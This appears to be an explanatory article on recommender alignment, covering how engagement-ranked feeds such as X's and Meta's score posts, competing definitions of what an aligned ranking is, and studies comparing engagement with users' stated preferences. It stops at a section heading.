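# Recommender alignment: getting ranking systems to serve human values

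## What does a recommender system optimize by default?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items for a person, usually without a search query. These systems arrange the feeds of Facebook, Instagram and X, suggest the next video on YouTube, and pick songs, news stories and products on many other services. Recommender systems go back to the collaborative filtering systems of the 1990s, which found patterns across users (people who liked this also liked that). Search alone would not be enough for news because, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022) point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, nobody can search for an event they have not heard of.

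Most recommender systems predict what each person will do with an item and rank the items with the most predicted activity first. The industry calls this activity engagement, which means any action a user takes on an item, such as clicking, liking, commenting, sharing or spending time watching it. Recommender alignment is the small research field that tries to make these systems serve what users and societies value more broadly.

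### From a whole platform to one feed

X, formerly Twitter, has published a working recommender system in unusual detail. It released the code for its "For You" feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and an updated version in May. X's (2026) notes on the May release describe the system's steps.

When a user opens the feed, the system first gathers candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from accounts the user doesn't. The posts from followed accounts are recent ones. To search the rest of the platform without much computation, one neural network turns the user's history into a list of numbers, a second turns every post into a list of the same length, and the system fetches the posts whose numbers best match the user's. It then filters out duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, paywalled posts the user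 cannot open, and anything from a blocked account or with a muted keyword.

For each remaining post, a larger model estimates the probability that this particular user will take each of 15 actions. These include liking, replying, reposting, pausing over the post and following its author, as well as blocking the author and reporting the post. The model evaluates each post separately, so its predictions do not depend on the other candidates. A formula then combines the 15 probabilities into one score. The system lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author, so that one account does not fill the screen, and adjusts the scores of posts from strangers. Finally, it sorts the posts by score, keeps the highest-ranked ones, and checks for deleted posts, spam and gore.

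Other companies use similar pipelines with different numbers of candidates. LinkedIn's system scores roughly 500 to 1,200 candidates per request, about 20,000 times a second, according to *TransX Technical Report* (Xu, Fang and colleagues, 2026). *Gryphon-v2* (2026), a paper about a service that measures success in listening time, describes a conventional pipeline with more than 15 candidate generators. Together they produce about 10,000 items, which a light model cuts to 3,000 before a heavier model ranks them. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, adds a final stage that composes about 70 alternative lists from 60 candidates and picks one whole list (*SWIM*, 2026).

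The model learns to make these predictions from the platform's own logs, which record responses only to items users saw. Xu and colleagues note that the model must also score the hundreds of candidates that are not shown in a given request, but these produce no responses to learn from. If a system wrongly gives an item a low score, it may collect little evidence of the mistake.

### The scoring formula

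In its simplest form the formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σ (weight × predicted probability)

Suppose a platform gives a like a weight of 1, a comment 10 and a share 20 (the numbers are invented). It has two items to rank for a user. For a friend's photo, the predicted probabilities are 0.20 for a like, 0.01 for a comment and 0.001 for a share. For an inflammatory post, they are 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01.

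- Friend's photo: 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.001 = 0.32
- Inflammatory post: 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.03 + 20 × 0.01 = 0.55

The user is four times as likely to like the photo, but the inflammatory post ranks first, mostly because of the comments it would attract. If the platform had weighted all three actions equally at 1, the same predictions would have put the photo first, with a score of 0.211 to the post's 0.09.

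Suppose the platform also has a toxicity score for each post, 0.02 for the photo and 0.6 for the inflammatory post, and subtracts half of it. The photo drops to 0.31 and the inflammatory post to 0.25, so the photo now ranks higher. Any penalty weight above about 0.40 would reverse the order. Toxicity here is a quality score, a rating of the item that does not depend on who is viewing it. Platforms add such terms, along with predicted answers to survey questions, but engagement normally makes up most of the sum.

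*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a daylong workshop with 18 participants, where most of the platforms represented were large. Participants from the companies said that actions which take effort or show intent, such as a long comment or a bookmark, tend to be better signs that a user will keep coming back. This partly explains why a ranking formula might weight a comment ten times as heavily as a like, though much of the evidence is internal data that the companies have not published. Cunningham and colleagues add that a real formula often has hundreds of further terms, and that its weights can change with the context.

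In 2023, Twitter became the first major platform to publish its engagement weights. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, examined the release in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* Engineers change the weights so often that Twitter stored them separately from the code and had to publish them separately. The code contained a multiplier of two to four on the scores of tweets by paying subscribers. Narayanan warned that this does not mean two to four times the audience, because the effect of a score on reach depends on the user, the tweet and how people react to it. X gives the form of the sum in the notes to its 2026 release and says that blocks, mutes and reports carry negative weights, but does not give the sizes of the weights.

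### What "maximize" can mean

Cunningham and colleagues distinguish four levels at which a company can maximize something. The common claim that platforms maximize engagement is more accurate at some of these levels than at others.

| Level | What the company does with the metric | Time scale | Typical metrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company goal | Sets a target for a team or the whole company | Ongoing | Daily active users, revenue, share of views that go to rule-breaking posts |
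| Holdout goal | Compares users who have the new features with a holdout group | 6 to 12 months | Change in daily active users, views or quality |
| Launch test | Decides whether one change goes live | 1 to 2 weeks | Change in clicks, views or quality |
| Term in the formula | Scores each item for each user | Every request | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

A holdout group is a set of users whom the platform keeps on an old version of the system so that it can measure the effect of a change, or of a year of changes. *TGR* (2026) describes how Tencent recently went through the two middle levels in order. The company tested a new way of finding candidates on 6% of traffic for two weeks, and clicks per view rose by 0.60% and total reading time by 1.70%. It then released the change to everyone and kept a long-term holdout group to continue measuring the effect.

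The usual top-level goal is retention, meaning whether users keep coming back, which companies measure by daily active users, for example. A business funded by subscriptions or advertising needs people to return, and a click matters mainly as a sign that they will. In 2012, YouTube switched from maximizing clicks alone to maximizing a mix of clicks and watch time. By the company's account, clicks fell at first, but retention rose in the long run.

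Recommender systems nevertheless rank by engagement from day to day, because retention is a poor ranking signal. Retention measures a person's behavior over weeks, whereas the ranking formula needs an immediate number for one person and one post. Retention also changes very little in experiments. Kuaishou tested a new final stage of its recommender for seven days on 5% of the traffic of a feed with more than 400 million daily users. Time in the app rose by 0.351% (95% confidence interval 0.27% to 0.42%). Seven-day retention rose by 0.048% (interval 0.01% to 0.09%), so the effect was barely distinguishable from zero even in a test of that size. Most companies have far fewer users to experiment on.

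A company could try to find the engagement weights that produce the most retention, but Cunningham and colleagues report no consensus on how to do it. Experiments would have to be large, long and numerous, so a company can test only a few of the possible combinations. Observational data are plentiful but confounded, since people who comment a lot differ from others in ways that also affect whether they return. Companies therefore set the weights partly by judgment.

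In launch tests, retention is often a guardrail, a metric that a change must not make worse. *Beyond Independent Predictions* (2026) describes a 14-day test in which Taobao, the Chinese shopping app, used it this way. The new model raised clicks by 0.70% and commercial revenue by 3.67%. The retention measure also rose slightly, by 0.23%, and Taobao released the model to all users.

### What a chronological feed costs a platform

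The obvious alternative to ranking by predicted engagement is to show the newest posts first. Facebook, LinkedIn, Instagram, Twitter and Reddit all used a chronological feed or some other method before switching to engagement ranking, Instagram and Twitter in 2016 and Reddit in 2021. Several platforms have since measured what they would lose by switching back.

The best-known measurement comes from the 2020 US election, when Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a sample of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Average time spent fell by about 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, while political attitudes did not change significantly. The volunteers were unusually heavy users. According to the research team's summary, *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study*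 (NYU Center for Social Media and Politics, 2023), participants who kept the algorithmic feed spent 73% more time a day than the average US monthly user, and those with the chronological feed spent 37% more. That is a drop of about 21%, but it may not be exactly the same for people who open the app twice a week.

Short tests can badly understate how much less people use a platform with a chronological feed. When Facebook tried a partly chronological feed in 2018, time spent was down only 3% after ten days, but it was still falling when the test ended. Twitter has the longest record, because it kept a group of users on the chronological timeline when it introduced ranking in 2016. In *Exposure to Marginally Abusive Content on Twitter*, Bandy and Lazovich (2023) studied a month of data from November 2021 and found that users with ranked timelines still saw more posts in total. Cunningham and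 colleagues put the difference at about 38% fewer impressions (single displays of a post) a day for the chronological group.

These figures do not isolate the effect of predicting engagement, because the comparison group had the full production system, with its quality scores and other terms, and the "chronological" feeds usually kept some filters and diversity rules. The experiments also measured only viewers, so they missed any effect on the people who write the posts. The public evidence is mostly about time and views rather than retention, but the workshop participants said that several platforms had seen substantially lower retention in their chronological groups, lasting for months or years. I would not use the figures to measure how much users lost, because someone who spends a fifth less time on Facebook may or may not miss it.

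### How companies build ranking models in 2026

Engineers used to design many of the prediction models' inputs by hand. X says it has now removed every hand-designed feature and relies on a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, which reads the sequence of a user's past likes, replies and shares. LinkedIn's version condenses the user's history into a compact memory and uses it to score every candidate, so it does not have to repeat the heavy computation each time. In a live test, it raised the click-through rate by 6.02% and conversions by 4.45% over LinkedIn's previous model.

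At Meta, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *SlimPer* that a standard transformer wastes computation on relating a user's past actions to one another, when the task is to relate them to one candidate item. Their model keeps a small fixed-size summary of the match between user and item and refines it at each layer, going back to the full history each time. It does the final ranking on Instagram's Reels and Feed, and newer variants process more than 10,000 past events per user. Its targets are the usual reshares, skips, likes, comments, follows and saves. In a side experiment, giving the model the context around each past event improved its predictions, but nearly all of the gain came from the kinds of action the user had taken, and hardly any from the content of the posts.

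Generative recommenders are a bigger departure because they produce item identifiers piece by piece, much as a language model produces words, and so need no separate search for candidates. Kuaishou's first large version, described in *OneRec Technical Report* (2025), roughly matched the company's entire existing pipeline on time spent in the app. When a second model chose among its outputs, it beat the pipeline by 0.54% on the main app and 1.24% on a lighter one, and Kuaishou gave it about a quarter of the traffic. At Kwai Brazil, according to *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026), a generative model supplies the candidates behind 57% of impressions, but conventional ranking stages still follow it. The core metric there is usage time per device.

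*Gryphon-v2* goes furthest, replacing the generators, the first cut and the final ranker with a single model. In its live test, total listening time rose by 1.62%. The model still predicts several outcomes for each item and combines them into one score the same way as the ranking model used as its teacher, so somebody has to decide how much each outcome counts.

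## What does it mean to align a recommender, and who works on it?

Whoever sets the weights in a scoring formula needs some idea of what makes a ranking good. People who work on recommender alignment agree that predicted engagement is not a good enough standard, but they disagree about whose wishes should count and whether a system should follow what people ask for or what they would ask for after thinking it over.

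### Whose goals count

Vendrov and Nixon (2019) wrote *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* for the effective altruism movement, which looks for the most useful ways of doing good. They define alignment in terms of the individual user, and propose that a system should optimize more for the user's "extrapolated volition", or what the user would want with more information and more time to deliberate. In one of their examples, the system gives the user a monthly summary of how their time was divided between politics, sports, entertainment and education. The user then sets an ideal division, and the system steers toward it.

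The definition requires a designer to make a claim about a choice that nobody has observed. The monthly summary avoids part of this problem because the user does the reflecting. The definition also counts other people only to the extent that the user would care about them on reflection.

Stray, Vendrov and colleagues (2021), in *What are you optimizing for?*, bring the other people in. They start from the value alignment problem in AI research, which is how to make a system behave according to the values of its principal, the person or group on whose behalf it acts. What they call the recommender alignment problem has three such parties: the users, the people who design the system, and society at large. Recommendations should serve the goals of all of them. (A 2020 version of the paper carried only the names of Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell. According to a footnote in the later version,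 the employer of Vendrov and Nixon had decided to withhold theirs.)

Including the designers makes a company's need for revenue a legitimate goal. It also guarantees conflicts, and Stray and colleagues do not try to say which goals should take priority. They criticize companies for fixing one problem at a time, often after it has spread, and note that a fix can cause a new problem that is harder to measure. For example, optimizing for time in the app instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but increase addiction. The problems that designers and their social circles notice also get attention first. In the 2021 paper, they therefore call for ways to involve users and other affected people earlier, and to learn values from them directly.

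The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues had 21 authors from universities, civil society groups and companies including Meta, Google and Spotify. They ask how recommenders can "enact the values of the individuals and societies that they serve". They treat the vocabularies of alignment, fairness, well-being and human rights as all being about values, without trying to reconcile them. A designer who accepts this has to name the values at stake and find a way to measure each one. The synthesis offers no general theory for combining these values and no process for deciding which come first.

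More recently, 16 experts returned the focus to individual users in *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025). They want platforms to optimize for long-term user value, which they define by users' "deliberative, forward-looking preferences or aspirations". This resembles extrapolated volition, but a companion note, the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025), requires evidence of desires that users, or a representative sample of them, have actually expressed, so a platform could not appeal to what an imagined, wiser user would want.

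Some researchers doubt that individual preferences are the right foundation. *Commonality in Recommender Systems* (2023) proposes that systems for cultural content should also follow principles from public service broadcasting, to support a democratic culture. In *Like It or Not*, Khosrowi and Beck (2026) go further and argue that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation. They challenge the usual justification, that recommenders benefit people by estimating and satisfying their preferences. This challenge applies most directly to the user-centered definitions, which still measure success by satisfied preferences, even though those preferences are better considered.

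### Values, stakeholders and harms

The 2022 synthesis applies value-sensitive design, which makes human values an explicit part of designing technology. It defines values as "what a person or group of people consider important in life". Its other main term is stakeholders, meaning everyone a design choice affects. A recommender's stakeholders include users, the creators who depend on it for an audience, the platform, and people who never use it. For example, driving directions that send traffic through a quiet neighborhood affect the residents whether or not they have the app. Users also care about what other users see, which is one reason they report posts as false.

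To find out which values matter, Stray and colleagues combined four existing compilations, including a large user research project at the BBC and a survey of AI ethics documents. They then took the result to a workshop organized through the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition of roughly 100 companies, universities, media organizations and civil society groups. About 40 people responded to the invitation. Of the 29 who gave their sector, 14 came from civil society, 8 from industry and 7 from universities.

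Almost all the participants were based in the United States. The authors had expected this and added ideas from the feminist ethic of care and from African philosophical traditions that emphasize relationships. After several rounds of merging and editing, they had a list of 32 values, which they do not present as universal. The list is a reasonable starting point for discussion, but 40 self-selected experts cannot show what billions of users consider important.

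People asked Stray and colleagues why they wrote about values rather than harms, since a system that contributes to depression seems more urgent than one that fails to inspire. They concede that the difference is sometimes only one of wording. One of their two reasons for writing about values comes from medical ethics, where the standard principles include doing good as well as avoiding harm.

The other argument is more practical. A ranking system needs an objective, and a list of things to avoid does not supply one. A news app with a rule against false news still needs a way to choose which of a thousand true stories to put first. This argument seems right for the ranking formula, which must give every item a score. It is weaker for regulation, because a law can forbid certain harms and leave the rest of the ranking to the company. The EU's Digital Services Act largely works this way, requiring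 the largest platforms to assess and reduce specified risks.

### A user who asks for dieting videos

One case in the synthesis shows how much the definitions differ. Suppose a user keeps asking for dieting videos, the platform can infer that this user probably has an eating disorder, and research links such videos to bad outcomes for people with eating disorders. A system that ranks by engagement would show more of the videos. The synthesis leaves open whether the platform may, or even must, refuse the user's requests.

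Under Vendrov and Nixon's definition, the platform should probably show fewer, because a well-informed user with time to think would presumably want to recover. But an eating disorder can affect what someone wants even after long reflection. The platform then has to guess what the user would want if healthy, and that guess could be right even if the user objects.

*Better Feeds* would instead favor showing the videos if the user has chosen dieting as a topic in the settings. Moehring and colleagues say platforms must honor such choices, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute considers them the most robust evidence of long-term value. If the same user expressed regret in a survey, that would count against the videos, but most users never receive such a survey.

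Under the 2021 definition, the answer depends on how the interests of the user, society and the company are weighted, but the definition does not give the weights. The user wants the videos, society has an interest in public health, and the company wants to keep the user without causing a scandal. The values in the 2022 list also conflict. Mental health is a reason to hold the videos back, control is a reason to show them, and privacy is a reason not to infer the disorder in the first place.

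The synthesis describes a method by Singh and colleagues that could avoid the diagnosis. It penalizes the system according to how large a share of "unhealthy" items its most exposed users receive. An ordinary dieter would lose little and nobody would get an endless stream of such videos, though somebody would still have to decide which ones count as unhealthy.

### Can anyone measure alignment?

An engineer on Netflix's recommender replied to the 2019 essay that the meaning of "aligned" was unclear. Without a way to measure how well a system serves users' interests, the engineer could not tell whether anyone was making progress. The engineer also argued that the systems were already aligned in a basic sense, because people would surely prefer recommendations from Netflix or YouTube to random ones.

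The engineer also asked a harder question: if Netflix recommended the uplifting documentaries that people say they want, and more of them cancelled, would that mean they truly preferred not to have Netflix? The company earns money from subscriptions, not viewing hours, so on this argument its interests differ from its customers' only if people pay for things they don't want.

Another commenter doubted even the comparison with random recommendations, and had tried to turn off YouTube's recommendations because they took up too much time. This commenter suggested, as a minimum standard, that a system is aligned if users are better off because it exists. That is testable in principle, though a test would have to remove the recommender and leave the rest of the service in place.

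In their 2022 synthesis, Stray and colleagues treat well-being or safety as social scientists treat any quantity they cannot observe directly. A good metric should look plausible, cover the relevant parts of the concept, agree with other accepted metrics of the same thing, and capture something that metrics of other things do not. It should also give similar results when repeated. For example, if older people read more slowly, a system that takes reading time as a sign of satisfaction will overestimate how satisfied they are. Metrics also change their meaning once something depends on them, as test scores do when teachers teach to the test. This approach provides many imperfect measurements, but not the single measure of alignment that the engineer was looking for.

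The Knight-Georgetown Institute ranks the kinds of evidence a platform can use to judge one value, long-term benefit to the user. Settings the user has chosen come first. If there are none, a platform can use the accounts a person follows, survey answers, or predictions of how people would answer. Surveys by outsiders then serve as a check. If meaningful numbers of users regret their time on the platform or report a loss of self-control, the design is failing them. Asking about regret helps with the engineer's puzzle, since one could ask both the people who cancelled and the people who stayed.

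Companies have adopted little of this. *Bringing Better Feeds to Life*, a follow-up commentary from the Knight-Georgetown Institute, reports that using surveys as a ranking signal is "far from pervasive". Most platforms do not keep a holdout group for longer than a business quarter, although *Better Feeds* calls for at least 12 months. The institute concludes that long-term value remains hard to define and measure.

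Researchers can also state in advance which outcomes they will judge a ranking by. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X against ten preregistered outcomes. Across the five rankings combined, political hostility between the parties fell slightly, but so did users' reports of positive experiences. Whether such a ranking is better aligned depends on how much each outcome matters, which more precise measurement would not settle.

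### Who works on it

In 2019, Vendrov and Nixon estimated that thousands of people worked on recommenders but that probably fewer than 100 worked full time on aligning them with what users value. They thought a research field of 10 to 30 people could, in three to five years, get companies to adopt aligned systems three years sooner than they otherwise would for commercial reasons. They gave these numbers as rough guesses.

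A field formed around a few organizations. Stray and Adler were at the Partnership on AI when they wrote the 2021 paper. By the time of the synthesis, Stray had moved to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which studies AI alignment in general. In January 2024 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2024) announced $60,000 in prizes for new ranking algorithms and planned to test the best ones on real feeds. The competition, called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, had 21 entries and eight finalists. Three of the five rankings in the 2026 experiment came from the competition, and the research team picked the other two.

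People who have worked inside the platforms form a second group. Jeff Allen, who leads research at the Integrity Institute, used to work at Facebook on the incentives it created for publishers, according to the institute's staff page. Ravi Iyer works at the Neely Center at the University of Southern California, which reported in January on a conference with speakers from Meta and universities (USC Marshall Neely Center, 2026). Allen and Iyer co-wrote *Better Feeds* with 14 others. The Knight-Georgetown Institute, which convened them, opened only in 2024, with backing from Georgetown University and the Knight Foundation.

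Many of the others who work on recommender alignment are university researchers in human-computer interaction, psychology and political science. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists 12 judges from 11 universities, including Stanford, Michigan, Princeton and Toronto.

Computer scientists who study recommenders have their own meetings. NORMalize, a workshop on normative recommender design (building systems around social norms such as diversity of viewpoints), first met in Singapore in 2023. *Normative Alignment of Recommender Systems via Internal Label Shift* (2026) cites both that workshop and the 2021 alignment paper, so the two groups read at least some of the same work. A separate workshop series on human-centered recommenders began in Sydney in 2025. Its second call for papers, *The 2nd Workshop on Human-Centered Recommender Systems* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues,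 2025), invites work on trust, safety and well-being. One of the organizers works at Kuaishou, which uses ranking models to increase time spent in its app.

### How young the field still is

The 2023 published version of the synthesis describes the field as "still emerging". The field has since grown. The 2026 experiment has 44 authors, more people than Vendrov and Nixon had imagined in the entire field, although many are political scientists or psychologists who presumably spend most of their time on other subjects. Several of these publications also share authors. Stray co-wrote the 2021 paper, the synthesis, *Better Feeds* and the 2026 experiment, and Hadfield-Menell co-wrote three of the four.

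Access to the platforms has improved less. The 2026 experiment changed feeds through a browser extension, so it did not depend on the companies' own systems, but it could not reach mobile apps. Recruiting was also expensive. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *Experiment Launched! Project Midpoint Update* reports that the team had budgeted $20 per installation, but advertisements during the 2024 election season cost $50 to $90 per installation, so the researchers turned to about a dozen market research firms. The extension was installed by 17,095 people, of whom 9,386 kept it for at least a week and completed a survey. In Europe, Article 40 of the Digital Services Act gives researchers a route to platform data, and the Integrity Institute has published a guide to what the platforms hold. Outsiders can use data to study what a ranking did, but they still cannot change the ranking and observe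 the effects.

Researchers have made the most progress on the need for a shared benchmark, at least for news. The 2021 paper called for standard data sets and test procedures. Two years later, European media companies at a workshop run by the AI4Media research project complained that existing benchmarks still focused on click-through rates or used simplistic ideas of diversity (*Factsheet Industry workshop*, 2023). *Informfully Recommenders* (2025) found no complete, dedicated set of tools for evaluating normative recommenders, and supplied one. The related Informfully platform lets researchers export an experiment and run it again with new participants. It had supported four field studies of news recommendation in Switzerland, Germany and the Netherlands, according to *From reproducible evidence to safer and more useful recommendations* (2026).

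General practice has changed less. *We're Still Doing It (All) Wrong* (2025) lists accuracy scores, which measure how well a system predicts ratings or picks out relevant items, as the usual focus of evaluation. The new tools make studies easier to repeat, but for a common benchmark, researchers would also have to agree on what a good result is. A team that follows *Better Feeds* would score the dieting case differently from one that follows Vendrov and Nixon.

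## Why do clicks and watch time differ from what people value?

Economists distinguish revealed preference, what a person's behavior suggests they want, from stated preference, what the person says they want when asked. Ranking by engagement relies on revealed preference, which often differs from stated preference. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that people engage more, on average, with posts that come close to breaking Facebook's rules, even when they say afterward that they dislike them. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an internal Facebook analysis from 2020, in which users rated the posts with the widest reach "good for the world" less often than average and "bad for the world" more often.

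Clicks differ from what people value partly because people have to decide whether to click before they know what they will get. Tom Cunningham, who has worked at Facebook and Twitter, compares this in *Ranking by engagement* (2023) to a market where customers choose apples only by how they look, and so end up with pretty apples that taste bland. News has this problem much more than jokes and photos, which viewers can judge at once. Dishonest publishers can use the most tempting headline they can invent, while honest ones are limited to true headlines, so the most tempting headlines are false more often than average. Readers become more skeptical, but some keep clicking because an intriguing headline might still be true.

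Missing information does not explain why people go on scrolling when they already know they will regret it.

### A model with two selves

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, start with the example of a party guest who has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping somebody will take it away. If the bowl held salad, the host could safely judge what guests want by how much they eat.

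In their model, two selves share one user, who sees items one at a time. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the user moves on to the next item automatically. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to stay. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app in the first place, and it knows that the impulsive self may take over later. Four numbers describe the situation:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self, for as long as it is interested.
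- W is the value of what the user could have done instead with the time one item takes.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness", after the British word for food that is hard to stop eating.

A session has two phases. The reflective self stays interested for 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the user would like to leave, but has to wait for an item that fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the phases gives:

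expected items per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If the benefit would be negative, the reflective self does not open the app, so both quantities are zero. The table applies the formulas to invented numbers, with W = 1.

| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Benefit to the reflective self |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
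| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded out | 1.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Harder to stop | 2 | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 0 |
| Harder still to stop | 2 | 0.5 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 |
| Harder to stop, but better | 3 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3 | 3 |

A platform that measures only session length would see the same doubling, from two items to four, in three of these cases, but the user's benefit doubles in one, halves in another and disappears in the third. If the platform then made the content slightly harder to stop consuming, the user would suddenly quit, after a long period in which every change had seemed to work. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only p varies, the value of p that maximizes time spent always leaves the reflective self with no benefit.

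The company in the model wants to make users as well off as possible, but it fails because it measures how well off they are by how much time they spend.

Time spent can still be a good guide. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the content that maximizes time can differ from the content that is best for the user in only two ways: it is harder to stop, or it holds the user's interest for longer while giving less per item, like a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, the user loses little when a platform maximizes time. For example, if p never exceeds 0.05, v always stays within 0.05 of 2, and the best possible session has four items, their formula limits the loss to about 0.5, out of a benefit of roughly 4. More moreish content can also leave the user better off. In the last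 row of the table, the user loses some time to the impulsive self but gains more from the better content.

The model shows that the gap can arise, but not how large it is on any real platform. It also assumes that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual preferences and that they stay fixed, although recommendations may change what people want.

### What Twitter's algorithm amplified

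In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) measured the gap on Twitter. In February 2023, they recruited 806 US adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each person and hid them while doing so. At the same time, the researchers retrieved the ten newest tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

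A chronological feed already reflects the user's deliberate choice of which accounts to follow. But if the algorithm picks angrier tweets from those accounts, the user may like those tweets better. So the researchers also asked users, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see more like it.

The table gives the main differences between the algorithm's tweets and the chronological ones. The differences are in standard deviations (SD), which measure how much an outcome varies within the chronological feed.

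| Outcome | Algorithm compared with chronological feed (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed in the tweet | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed in the tweet | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed in the tweet | +0.22 |
| Partisanship (distance from the political center) | +0.24 |
| Hostility toward the opposing political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| Reader's view of the opposing side | −0.17 |
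| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

Among political tweets alone, the difference in expressed anger was 0.75 SD. The results supported four of the five hypotheses that Milli and colleagues had registered in advance. The fifth was that the algorithm would make readers happier and less angry, sad or anxious, on the theory that people return to a platform that makes them feel good. Instead, readers felt more of all four emotions. When GPT-4, a language model, rated the tweets in place of the readers, the overall pattern was the same.

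The last two rows matter most for the gap between engagement and what people value. Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, so engagement was somewhat useful as a guide to what they wanted. It failed for political tweets, where users said they wanted the algorithm's choices less than the newest tweets from accounts they followed.

The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. The study also covers only one moment, so it doesn't measure whether a reader who feels worse about the other party right after a tweet still feels that way a week later.

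### Ranking by what users said they wanted

Milli and colleagues also simulated a different ranking. They scored each of a user's roughly 20 tweets 1 if the user wanted more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if the user did not want more, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. These tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious, partisan and hostile than the ones the algorithm selected.

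However, nearly all of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other side. The drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between this ranking and the algorithm's. It seems that many people, on reflection, still want to hear mostly from their own side. By contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that ranking by stated preference on Facebook reduced favoritism toward a user's own racial or religious group. Political loyalty may therefore be more deliberate than other kinds of group bias.

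The researchers avoided much of the problem by breaking ties in favor of tweets without hostility. Hostile content fell sharply, and users did not see more from their own side. But that rule adds a value the users had not been asked about. The pool of tweets was also tiny, and the engagement algorithm had picked about half of it. A platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would be glad to see.

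### Which actions reflect a person's values

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the gap depends on which actions a platform counts. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 American X users in September and October 2024. They asked the users about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and security, and had a language model identify the same values in the posts.

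People followed accounts that roughly shared their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 between a user's values and those in those accounts' posts. But the values the algorithm promoted from among those posts had a correlation of −0.15 with the user's own. The mismatch was much larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication the Republican correlation was slightly positive.

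Likes and reposts matched people's values fairly well, with correlations between 0.22 and 0.41 depending on the party and the action. Replies showed almost no correlation with values (−0.07 for Democrats and 0.06 for Republicans). People often reply to argue. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted reply could count up to 27 times as much as a predicted like, so arguing with a post could bring the user more posts like it. Epstein and colleagues have not shown that this loop causes the mismatch, and their data on personal engagement come from only 961 actions by 149 people. Holding a value is also different from wanting to read about it, so somebody who cares deeply about nature may not want a feed full of forests.

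### Feeds that young adults arranged by hand

The two studies of Twitter and X asked people to react to posts or describe their values. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young adults built a whole feed instead.

Participants first had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and respond as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same categories and divided ten coins among them according to how much similar content they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but had not engaged with them any more than with low-quality ones. The final sample was 20 people aged 19 to 24. The researchers had dropped four others who showed no gap between engagement and stated preference, so we cannot estimate from this study how common the gap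 is.

In an interview, each participant chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided 18-year-old or a young conservative) and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts, discarding any they thought unsuitable. Most of the discussion was about balance and accuracy. Eleven participants mentioned trustworthy or accurate content, nine educational value, seven relevance and five entertainment. Some values applied to the feed as a whole. For example, one participant put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader would not get only one kind of content. Questions about single posts could not detect this preference.

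The researchers compared these feeds with a ranking of the same posts by their total engagement on Facebook. The handmade feeds resembled that ranking less than random orderings did, and they put more trustworthy sources at the top. Most participants found their own feeds more satisfying, and one called the engagement-ranked feed a "war zone". However, participants were judging their own work, and the comparison feed was not personalized as a real feed would be.

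Unlike the stated-preference ranking on Twitter, the handmade feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement-ranked feed. Kim and colleagues take this to suggest that following stated preferences need not create echo chambers. I find this evidence weak because the researchers deliberately included both political sides in the pool, and it is easier to choose opposing views for an imaginary 18-year-old than to read them every evening.

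### Why people's answers can mislead too

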